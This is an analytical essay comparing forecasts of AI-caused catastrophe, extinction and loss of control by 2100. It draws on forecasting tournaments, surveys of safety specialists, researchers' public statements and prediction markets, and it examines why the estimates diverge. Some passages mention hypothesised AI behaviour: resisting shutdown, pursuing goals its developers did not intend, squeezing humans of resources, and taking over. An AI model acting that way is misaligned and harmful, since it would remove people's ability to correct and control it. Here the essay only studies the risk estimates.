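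The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers combined experts and superforecasters in the same teams, and in the fourth the teams could read each other's arguments and revise their forecasts again. The institute offered prizes for written arguments that persuaded other people and made their forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament for its estimates of biological risk, notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

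Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
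| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is eight times as high. For 2030, the ratios are 35 for catastrophe and 200 for extinction. This pattern would arise if the experts expected dangerous AI much earlier, since a 20-year difference in expected arrival matters less over a longer period.

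Timing explains only part of the gap, though. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the roughly two dozen AI experts, so the experts' median was still six times as high. The superforecasters' rise is uncertain because the follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction, and their median for extinction from all causes was already 1% in the main tournament.

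The gap also extended beyond AI. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

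Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Although the superforecasters considered an AI catastrophe unlikely, both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an imaginary extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different dangers.

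### What the forecasters argued about

Some of the main arguments for a low number apply only to extinction. Participants pointed out that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, and that an AI system would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. These are good reasons to doubt that fewer than 5,000 people would survive, but they hardly suggest that the survivors would still run the world. A superforecaster could accept both arguments and give 0.38% for extinction but a far higher number for loss of control, and no question in the tournament would have revealed the difference.

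Other arguments do concern control. Sceptics thought people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because the risk would be obvious, and that regulation would work. Others replied that people would hand over control anyway because it would be so much more efficient, and that a sudden jump in AI's abilities would leave people little time to react. Some worried that AI systems might resist being shut down, or use up resources that humans need. Sceptics answered that safety research was growing and that AI could help with it.

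Karger and colleagues report that after months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed the format. One doubted that slow exchanges in comment threads could handle such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Better conversations might have produced more agreement, but the results don't show that they would have.

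Who took part may matter more. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had trouble recruiting experts, and 51% of those they recruited dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for a high risk. This is plausible but untested. The comparison included only about 30 AI experts, so a few such people could shift the median.

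The LEAP results fit the suspicion that the 2022 experts were unusually worried. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half of what the XPT's AI experts had given in 2022, even though AI advanced enormously between the two surveys. But the two panels contain different kinds of experts, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any individual became less worried.

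### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people by comparing their forecasts with what happened. The XPT's organisers could do this for short-run questions, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to pay anyone. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. It works like this:

1. A participant gives their own probability for the event.
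2. The same participant predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will say.
3. The organisers collect everyone's forecasts and compare each prediction with the forecasts that the groups actually gave.
4. The closer the predictions, the higher the participant's score.

Suppose someone believes an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 20% likely, but predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 3% and the AI experts' median 10%. If the actual medians are 2.13% and 12%, the predictions are off by 0.87 and 2 percentage points. Those errors determine the score, and the person's own 20% estimate doesn't affect it.

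*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes this method, in which top forecasters predict the judgments of other top forecasters, for this kind of problem. The argument for it is that if the others are competent and take the task seriously, their answers will end up near what the evidence supports, so studying the evidence is a good way to predict them. Studying it also helps forecasters make better forecasts of their own.

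This scoring method rewards agreement, even when people agree on something false. If every group overlooks the same danger, nobody's score falls. A researcher with private knowledge of an AI company's plans gains nothing from it, except perhaps by guessing how much less the others know. The method also rewards knowing the other participants. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which could explain their advantage.

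People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts had medians of 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 12% and 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters had medians of 1.82% and 0.088%. If reciprocal scores indicate good judgment, these lower estimates deserve extra weight.

But the result could also come from people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Superforecasters' medians were low, so participants who projected their own views onto them would be nearly right if they believed 1% and badly wrong if they believed 30%. Low estimates would then go with high scores even if they were no more accurate. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Some evidence links high reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but there is none yet for questions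 about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well on the tournament's short-run questions, so those questions don't settle the matter.

### Strong forecasters with a high number

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published a much higher estimate for a question about control. Samotsvety is a small team that recruits mainly people with very strong records on public forecasting sites. It gave a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100", where "misaligned" means that the AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

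The forecast assumes that no earlier catastrophe prevents people from building the relevant kind of AI, which is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic situation. This assumption probably makes little difference to the estimate. For example, a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would lower the 25% forecast to 22.5% overall.

The 25% combines eleven forecasts that ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, it gives about 21%, while the ordinary mean is 28%. So neither a single extreme forecast nor an averaging method that favours high numbers explains the 25%.

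Samotsvety's members had also prepared more than most survey respondents. Most had read Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though some may only have skimmed it, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. The member who collected the forecasts had expected a lot of scepticism about the report, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070.

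Samotsvety acknowledges that some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism and may have biased its forecasts. The five members who hadn't been highly engaged in that movement before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group. The difference is consistent with such a bias, but five people are too few to show how much the movement influenced the others.

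The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and Samotsvety's 25% for takeover are consistent only if about one takeover in 66 leads to extinction by 2100. Greenblatt's guess was one in four, though it includes extinctions long after the takeover. The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is easier to reconcile with Samotsvety's estimate, but more than nine in ten takeovers would still have to happen without killing a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone who expects AI systems to take power quietly and then leave people alone could believe that. It seems unlikely that most of the superforecasters did, so the two groups probably disagreed about the chance of takeover itself. Some of Samotsvety's members are also superforecasters, so people with good forecasting records evidently don't all give low estimates.

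## What do AI safety specialists, company insiders and prominent scientists say?

AI safety specialists give some of the highest estimates of any group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in research on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median of the 59 published answers was 25%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the AI researchers in ESPAI.

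This survey is unusually useful because few others ask about control with a 2100 deadline, but its question doesn't mention AI. Respondents had to include engineered plagues and nuclear wars, and one wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. AI was probably the main danger for most attendees, but the 25% is only an upper limit on the median for AI alone.

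The mean answer was 34%, and the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. These specialists disagree very widely, even though they mostly know one another's arguments.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of this. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. People who expected it later tended to give lower probabilities of disaster, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means the dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The link might look stronger in a more varied group, because half of these respondents chose dates between 2031 and 2036.

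### What the attendees counted as disempowerment

The respondents' comments show that they weren't all estimating the same event. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence" on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many of our values. A third put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most of us have over our time even today.

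Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether the question covered a permanent dictatorship set up using AI. Nearly everyone would be powerless in such a state, but a few humans would still be in charge, so humanity wouldn't have lost control to AI. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted people who work on existential risk to put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to take over and, for example, set up a permanent authoritarian state.

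### The guest list

One critic of the published results objected that the organisers had chosen the guests partly because they agreed with a particular circle, centred on effective altruism and a few research offices. According to the critic, the organisers then recommended memos by some of the circle's most central people, polled the guests and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

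An organiser accepted the description of the guests as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence, because attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. This is a reasonable reply about the memos, which mainly concerned priorities, but it does little to answer the complaint about the guest list.

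The bias could run in either direction, though. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views on AI risk, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented. More academics would probably have lowered the median, and more people from MIRI would almost certainly have raised it.

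### Earlier estimates from safety researchers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean 40%. The mean was 80% among respondents from MIRI and 21% among those from OpenAI, so a survey's overall result can depend heavily on where its respondents work.

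The same year, another team published a survey of 75 researchers at some of the same organisations. The question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, so the answers should have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey. But the median was 10%, and 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years.

Part of the gap comes from MIRI's staff, who made up 19% of the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the other survey. But without MIRI and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean was still 28%, compared with the other survey's 23%. The other survey also offered a list of answers, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers look more normal. Bensinger's respondents may have known that he was a pessimist.

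Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years. Ord thought AGI might well arrive after that period, so his estimate with no deadline was higher. The main questions in the 2021 surveys had no deadline, and the 2026 survey wasn't limited to AI. The figures therefore can't show whether safety specialists have become more or less worried since 2020.

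### Statements by named people

Individuals rarely estimate the risk by 2100 specifically. A person's estimate for an earlier date is a minimum for their 2100 figure, and an estimate with no deadline is a maximum.

| Person and date | Probability | Event | Period | Relation to a 2100 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | Minimum |
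| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | None given | Maximum |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Not comparable |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Minimum |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Minimum |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | Minimum |
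| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover, if development runs at full speed | 3 years | Minimum, on that condition |

Christiano's estimates are the most useful for the question of control, because he defined what he meant by a takeover. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on 9 November 2026, he described it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but said it would end human self-determination even if nobody did.

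*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes these remarks under a subtitle with the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano made a weaker claim, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. For that to be true, AI must be a more likely cause of death than cancer or heart disease, but its probability needn't be above 50%.

Christiano gave his one-year estimate a week later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview. He added that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. This fits his coin flip over three years, since a constant risk of about 21% a year would produce it:

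1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 0.51

He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if companies didn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a takeover risk above 10% implies that humans would lose control in more than 30% of the cases where companies built it that fast (0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30). According to Axios, he had written in September that without more robust alignment, he expected us to permanently lose control of superintelligence. His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether companies slow down and whether alignment research succeeds before they build superintelligence.

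Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reports that Hubinger considered the current risks low. It also presents the estimate as the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the sentence Axios quotes. With that condition, the figure would be the risk if proper safeguards are missing, not Hubinger's estimate of the overall risk.

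An estimated chance of extinction can imply a much higher chance of takeover. If takeover were the only route to extinction, someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% and with Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction would have to put takeover at about 40%. Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave his one-in-three estimate at a summit on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). The same calculation would put his chance of takeover at 133%, which is impossible, so he must think either that more than a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone or that AI could kill everyone without taking over.

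### Hinton's 10–20%

Hinton has given nearly the same probability for several different events. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reports his estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. A few months later he told CBS there was a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over", as quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The takeover figure should normally be the higher of the two.

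Hinton's estimate of the risk also hardly changed as his expected dates got closer. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he thought 10% was a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of extinction and 1% would be silly, but said nobody knew how to work out a sensible figure. The same report attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

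In October, Hinton again gave 10–20%, this time for extinction in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He compared it to a 10% chance that a car will overturn, which is enough to keep most people from getting in.

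Hinton's 10–20% estimate may not be his own best guess. In 2024 he said on video that he thought the existential threat was more than 50% likely, but that 10–20% was plausible after accounting for the people he knew who thought it was lower. Adjusting for other people's opinions is sensible, but anyone who averages Hinton's 10–20% with his colleagues' estimates will partly count the colleagues twice.

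### Looser warnings and outright scepticism

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told Australia's ABC in 2023 that the chance of a catastrophic outcome was about 20%. That figure included people turning AI against humanity, so only part of it concerns losing control to AI. Amodei's 25% is even less clearly defined, and might even cover mass unemployment.

LeCun thinks any such figure is a wild guess. In the comparison Axios quoted in September 2026, he ranked AI doom as far less likely than a "nuclear Holocaust" but gave no probability for either. The XPT's superforecasters also thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe, but they thought it was more likely to cause human extinction.

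In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives reasons for doubting that AI will soon escape human control. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the software and algorithms they depend on, but sees no sign of a process that would keep accelerating without people. He compares creating such a process to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also argues that today's systems pursue objectives people set for them, and that nobody has explained how such a system would arrive at a new conceptual framework, such as general relativity.

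If Klainerman is right, a sudden intelligence explosion is much less likely, and short-range estimates like Christiano's are too high. The argument is weaker against a gradual loss of control through dependence, which doesn't require AI to improve itself. Klainerman also limits his forecast to "the foreseeable future", which may end long before 2100. He says it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill us all, but gives no probability of his own.

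In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to putting numbers on the risk. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, journalists and the public assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. But the lack of a record is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that the risk is negligible.

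### What the insiders' warnings are worth

Company researchers see models before the public does, so their views on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two are worth listening to. They have no such advantage in predicting how governments will respond or what the world will look like in 2070.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and some readers took it for "fear marketing", because saying that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Companies that already dominate the market might also benefit from strict regulation. But Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one, which is unlikely to attract investors, and Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning.

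Christiano also argued against the apparent interests of a company he helps to oversee. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months at least. This makes a financial motive unlikely, but he gave the number while arguing for a pause, so it isn't necessarily neutral. He also admitted that few people share his view.

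Insiders suggest that public statements are too mild. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both were giving their impressions of colleagues, and neither gave numbers.

A similar suspicion arose in 2021, when Bensinger's anonymous survey produced higher estimates than most of about fifteen earlier ones. One researcher admitted giving lower figures in conversation with people who might find high ones off-putting. But three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone doesn't explain the difference.

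Any collection of public estimates also leaves out many of the least worried people. LeCun, Huang and Klainerman all reject the predictions of doom, but none offers a percentage to average. People who consider the idea absurd have little reason to work out whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.001%, while those who believe it is 30% have a strong reason to publicize their estimate.

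## What do prediction markets and forecasting sites show, and what can their prices mean?

In June 2026, traders on the play-money market Manifold put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%. In autumn 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar event at about 2%. Both sites update their figures whenever somebody trades or forecasts, so the figures can reflect news much sooner than a survey can. But hardly anyone can profit from correctly predicting human extinction, so the incentives that make market prices informative about elections mostly fail here.

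### How the sites arrive at a number

Metaculus users each enter a probability, without needing someone to bet against them, and the site displays the median as the "community prediction". Users earn points for accuracy once the answer is known.

On Manifold, people trade shares with a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.14 mana corresponds to a 14% probability. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy "yes", which raises the price, and anyone who thinks it is lower can buy "no".

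Real-money exchanges such as Kalshi work the same way with dollars. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* describes billions of dollars in bets each month, including $400 million on Donald Trump's inauguration. It also gives a case where prices seem to have beaten experts. In June 2025, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea of a US strike on Iran's nuclear programme, while traders gave strikes that week a 58% chance. It later emerged that seven American bombers were already on their way, and the bet paid out within days. There seems to be no real-money price for an AI takeover by 2100.

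### The latest readings

The most popular Metaculus question is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima posted in 2017. It covers every cause of extinction. In 2024, lbiii posted *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, a threshold that matches the XPT's definition of extinction. The third is whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The Manifold question is listed in *Markets by James Dillard*, and users had traded about 4.2 million mana on it.

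| Event | Site | Probability | People | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction before 2100, any cause | Metaculus | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans are extinct five years after AGI | Metaculus | 1% | 168 | Between July and October 2026 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

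The third figure was 1.8% in November 2025, when 142 forecasters had answered will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* It then fell slightly during a year of rapid AI progress. A smaller group of Metaculus users expected about 8.8 billion people to be alive five years after AGI, more than are alive now.

The two sites' estimates differ partly because they combine opinions differently. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median was 1.0% and the mean 19.1%. If both figures weight everyone equally, the higher half of the answers must have averaged at least 37%. The displayed median of 1% gives no sign of this. On Manifold, people with such high estimates can raise the price by buying "yes" until they run out of mana or choose to stop. Manifold's 14% lies between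 the Metaculus median and mean.

### Questions about control

Very few questions are about control. The closest on Manifold is *Which AI future will we get?*, which runs until 2150 and has five options borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In one option, AI is autonomous and acts as "benevolent gods", and in another it causes "our extinction or similar". Humans would no longer decide the main course of events in either, so adding their prices gives a rough price for loss of control.

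| Option | With 55 traders | With 69 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI acts as "benevolent gods" | 34% | 19% |
| AI causes extinction or similar | 9% | 30% |
| Sum | 43% | 49% |

The price of extinction more than tripled while the sum rose by only six points. Perhaps these traders were more confident that AI will end up in charge than about how it will treat people, but there were so few of them that the pattern may be due to chance. The market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its prices as a guide when deciding which option won, which gives traders who expect this a reason to copy the current price.

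Another approach treats a loss of control as an early step toward extinction. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, gives a 34% chance if AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. No more than two people have traded on it, so the comparison isn't useful.

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists markets on related questions. Traders who had to assume that AI kills everyone thought the most likely method was a slow squeeze on resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. Many of the markets had little money in them, and a commenter called them "mana-weighted polls", which seems fair.

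Metaculus also asks more broadly, in *Will there be a positive transition*, whether the move to a world with AI far more intelligent than people will turn out well. In April 2025, 423 users gave a median forecast of 50.8%, with a middle range of 22% to 75%. Subtracting the median from 100% doesn't give the probability of losing control, because some users may doubt that such a transition will ever happen and others may count rule by a benevolent AI as positive. But the site's forecast for extinction is only 1%, which suggests that its users see many ways for things to go badly that leave people alive.

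### Multiplying the Ragnarök questions

Metaculus users have also answered a set of linked questions, the Ragnarök series, so the site's figures can be checked against one another. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) asks whether the population will fall by that much in any five-year period, which is nearly the same event as the forecasting studies' global catastrophe. The forecast was 35% in October 2025, with 413 forecasters. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe occurred. That forecast was 27% in October 2025 and 25% in June 2026, when 468 people had forecast.

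P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.27 ≈ 0.09

The newer figure of 25% also gives about 9%. That is well above the 5% from LEAP's median expert in 2026 and about four times the 2.13% from the XPT's superforecasters in 2022.

A 9% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction can both be right, and two other forecasts help explain the difference. In June 2026, 329 Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The chance of AI causing a near-extinction is then 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 2.6%. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, and 44 users gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below that number. Multiplying 2.6% by 22% gives about a 0.6% chance of extinction.

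The chained figure for extinction through AI is lower than the 1% for extinction from any cause, so the two are consistent. It fits less well with the direct answer of 2% for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people, which is more than three times as high. But the last link in the chain covers population collapses from any cause, and an AI system that had already killed 95% of humanity might well be more likely than a famine to kill the rest.

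The agreement is also recent. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Metaculus gave 0.3% for extinction while the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population. Those figures are compatible, but only if humanity would survive about 39 out of 40 such collapses.

The links themselves have moved a great deal. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page shows much higher readings for two of the three in about October 2024:

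| Question | About October 2024 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by 10% or more within five years, by 2100? | 30% | 35% |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 37% | 25% |
| Will an AI catastrophe kill 95% or more? | 68% | 30% |
| Product | 7.5% | 2.6% |

Most of the drop came from the last question, on the 95% threshold in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). By December 2024 its median forecast had already fallen from 68% to 45% in two months, with only 15 more forecasters and a middle range of 13% to 86%. It is hard to think of a discovery in that time that should have changed anyone's mind so much about how lethal an AI disaster would be. When forecasts are this spread out, a few people joining or revising their forecasts can move the median a long way.

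Different users also answer different questions, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out, so the medians for related questions may be inconsistent even if each user's forecasts are consistent. Individuals can also have a large influence on the estimates. One forecaster quoted in *Is It So Much to Ask* thought one of their comments had shifted the community's estimates by about 10%.

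Manifold traders once priced human extinction from any cause before 2030 below extinction caused by AI in the same period. A commenter on the Manifold question blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than the broader event that contains it. The ESPAI respondents answered in a similar pattern when their question mentioned inability to control AI. On a market, though, a trader should be able to profit by correcting the mistake. Nobody did, perhaps because the profit available was too small.

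### Who gets paid if the world ends?

Suppose a trader thinks AI has a 30% chance of wiping out humanity and sees a "yes" share for sale at 14 cents. On an election market, a share priced that far below the trader's estimate would be a bargain. This one is worthless to anyone who plans to hold it, because it pays nothing if humanity survives and the trader won't be alive to collect if it doesn't. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* concludes that traders have an incentive to bet on "no", which at least gives them a chance of a profit.

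The profit is tiny. A person who buys "no" at 86 cents in 2026 and receives a dollar in 2100 waits about 74 years for 14 cents:

(1 / 0.86)^(1/74) − 1 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2% a year

Someone who is certain that humanity will survive, and who can earn 3% a year elsewhere, should pay no more than 11 cents for a "no" share that pays $1 in 2100 (1 / 1.03^74 ≈ 0.11). On a real-money exchange that paid no interest on stakes, the price of "yes" could therefore be as high as 89% before even this person had a financial reason to bet against it. Nobody has a financial reason to buy "yes" and keep it at any price above zero.

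People can still make money by reselling. If a trader expects public fear of AI to grow, "yes" at 14 cents may be a good purchase, because someone may pay 20 cents next year. But the price then depends on what traders expect other traders to pay, and may never have much to do with the danger itself. Since people have too little reason to buy either "yes" or "no", we can't tell whether the price is too high or too low.

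Play money changes this a little. Manifold users can't spend mana on real goods before a catastrophe, so many presumably trade to express an opinion or build a reputation. Manifold has also offered interest-free loans on bets, which let users bet mana that would otherwise be tied up. Metaculus doesn't tie up money, but its users won't receive a score if everyone is dead, and some have joked about forecasting low for that reason.

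Thin trading is another problem. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* notes that markets with few traders and little money are less accurate, and that setting up a market isn't enough to produce good prices. Manifold's main extinction market has a respectable 814 traders, but most of the more interesting questions have had fewer than a hundred.

If an AI takeover spared people, some winning traders would at least be alive to collect, but they could do so only if the AI systems in charge allowed it and somebody had declared that control was lost. Exchanges already have trouble settling much simpler questions. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which the small print said included being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". The column raises the question of whether half an hour stuck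 in a lift would count. For AI, traders would have to agree on whether humans are still in control when automated systems run most companies and armies but a government could, on paper, switch them off. They would also have to trust that whoever settled the contract was free to rule either way.

The chance of extinction can distort other prices as well. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a toy example of a contract on an event with a 50% chance of happening. In a third of the remaining cases humanity dies out, and the model treats this as breaking even, because no one is left to miss the stake. If p is the price, a trader breaks even overall when:

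0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1/3) × p = p, so p = 0.60

If humanity has a 5/6 chance of surviving, a trader should pay 60 cents for a contract on an event that is only 50% likely. The price is the probability of the event given that humanity survives, or 0.5 ÷ (5/6).

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects unaligned AI to kill everyone, found a way to bet despite these problems. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, so Yudkowsky could use the money even if he turned out to be right. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030.

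The bet is almost entirely about extinction through AI that nobody controls. Caplan wins if any biological humans are "still running around" on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if AI took over and left a few million survivors. He would also win if a human deliberately used AI to end the world.

The bet is weak evidence of how likely either man thought that outcome was. Doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either.

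Sumner's point applies to both sides of the bet. Someone who expects doom could take either this bet or a bank loan, and doom would cancel the repayment of either. If the bank charges less, the loan is better, whether the chance of doom is 1% or 90%. Caplan's choice between paying Yudkowsky and investing the $100 works the same way, because neither the repayment nor the investment would be useful after extinction. So the bet's terms mostly reflect interest rates and whether the borrower can be trusted to pay.

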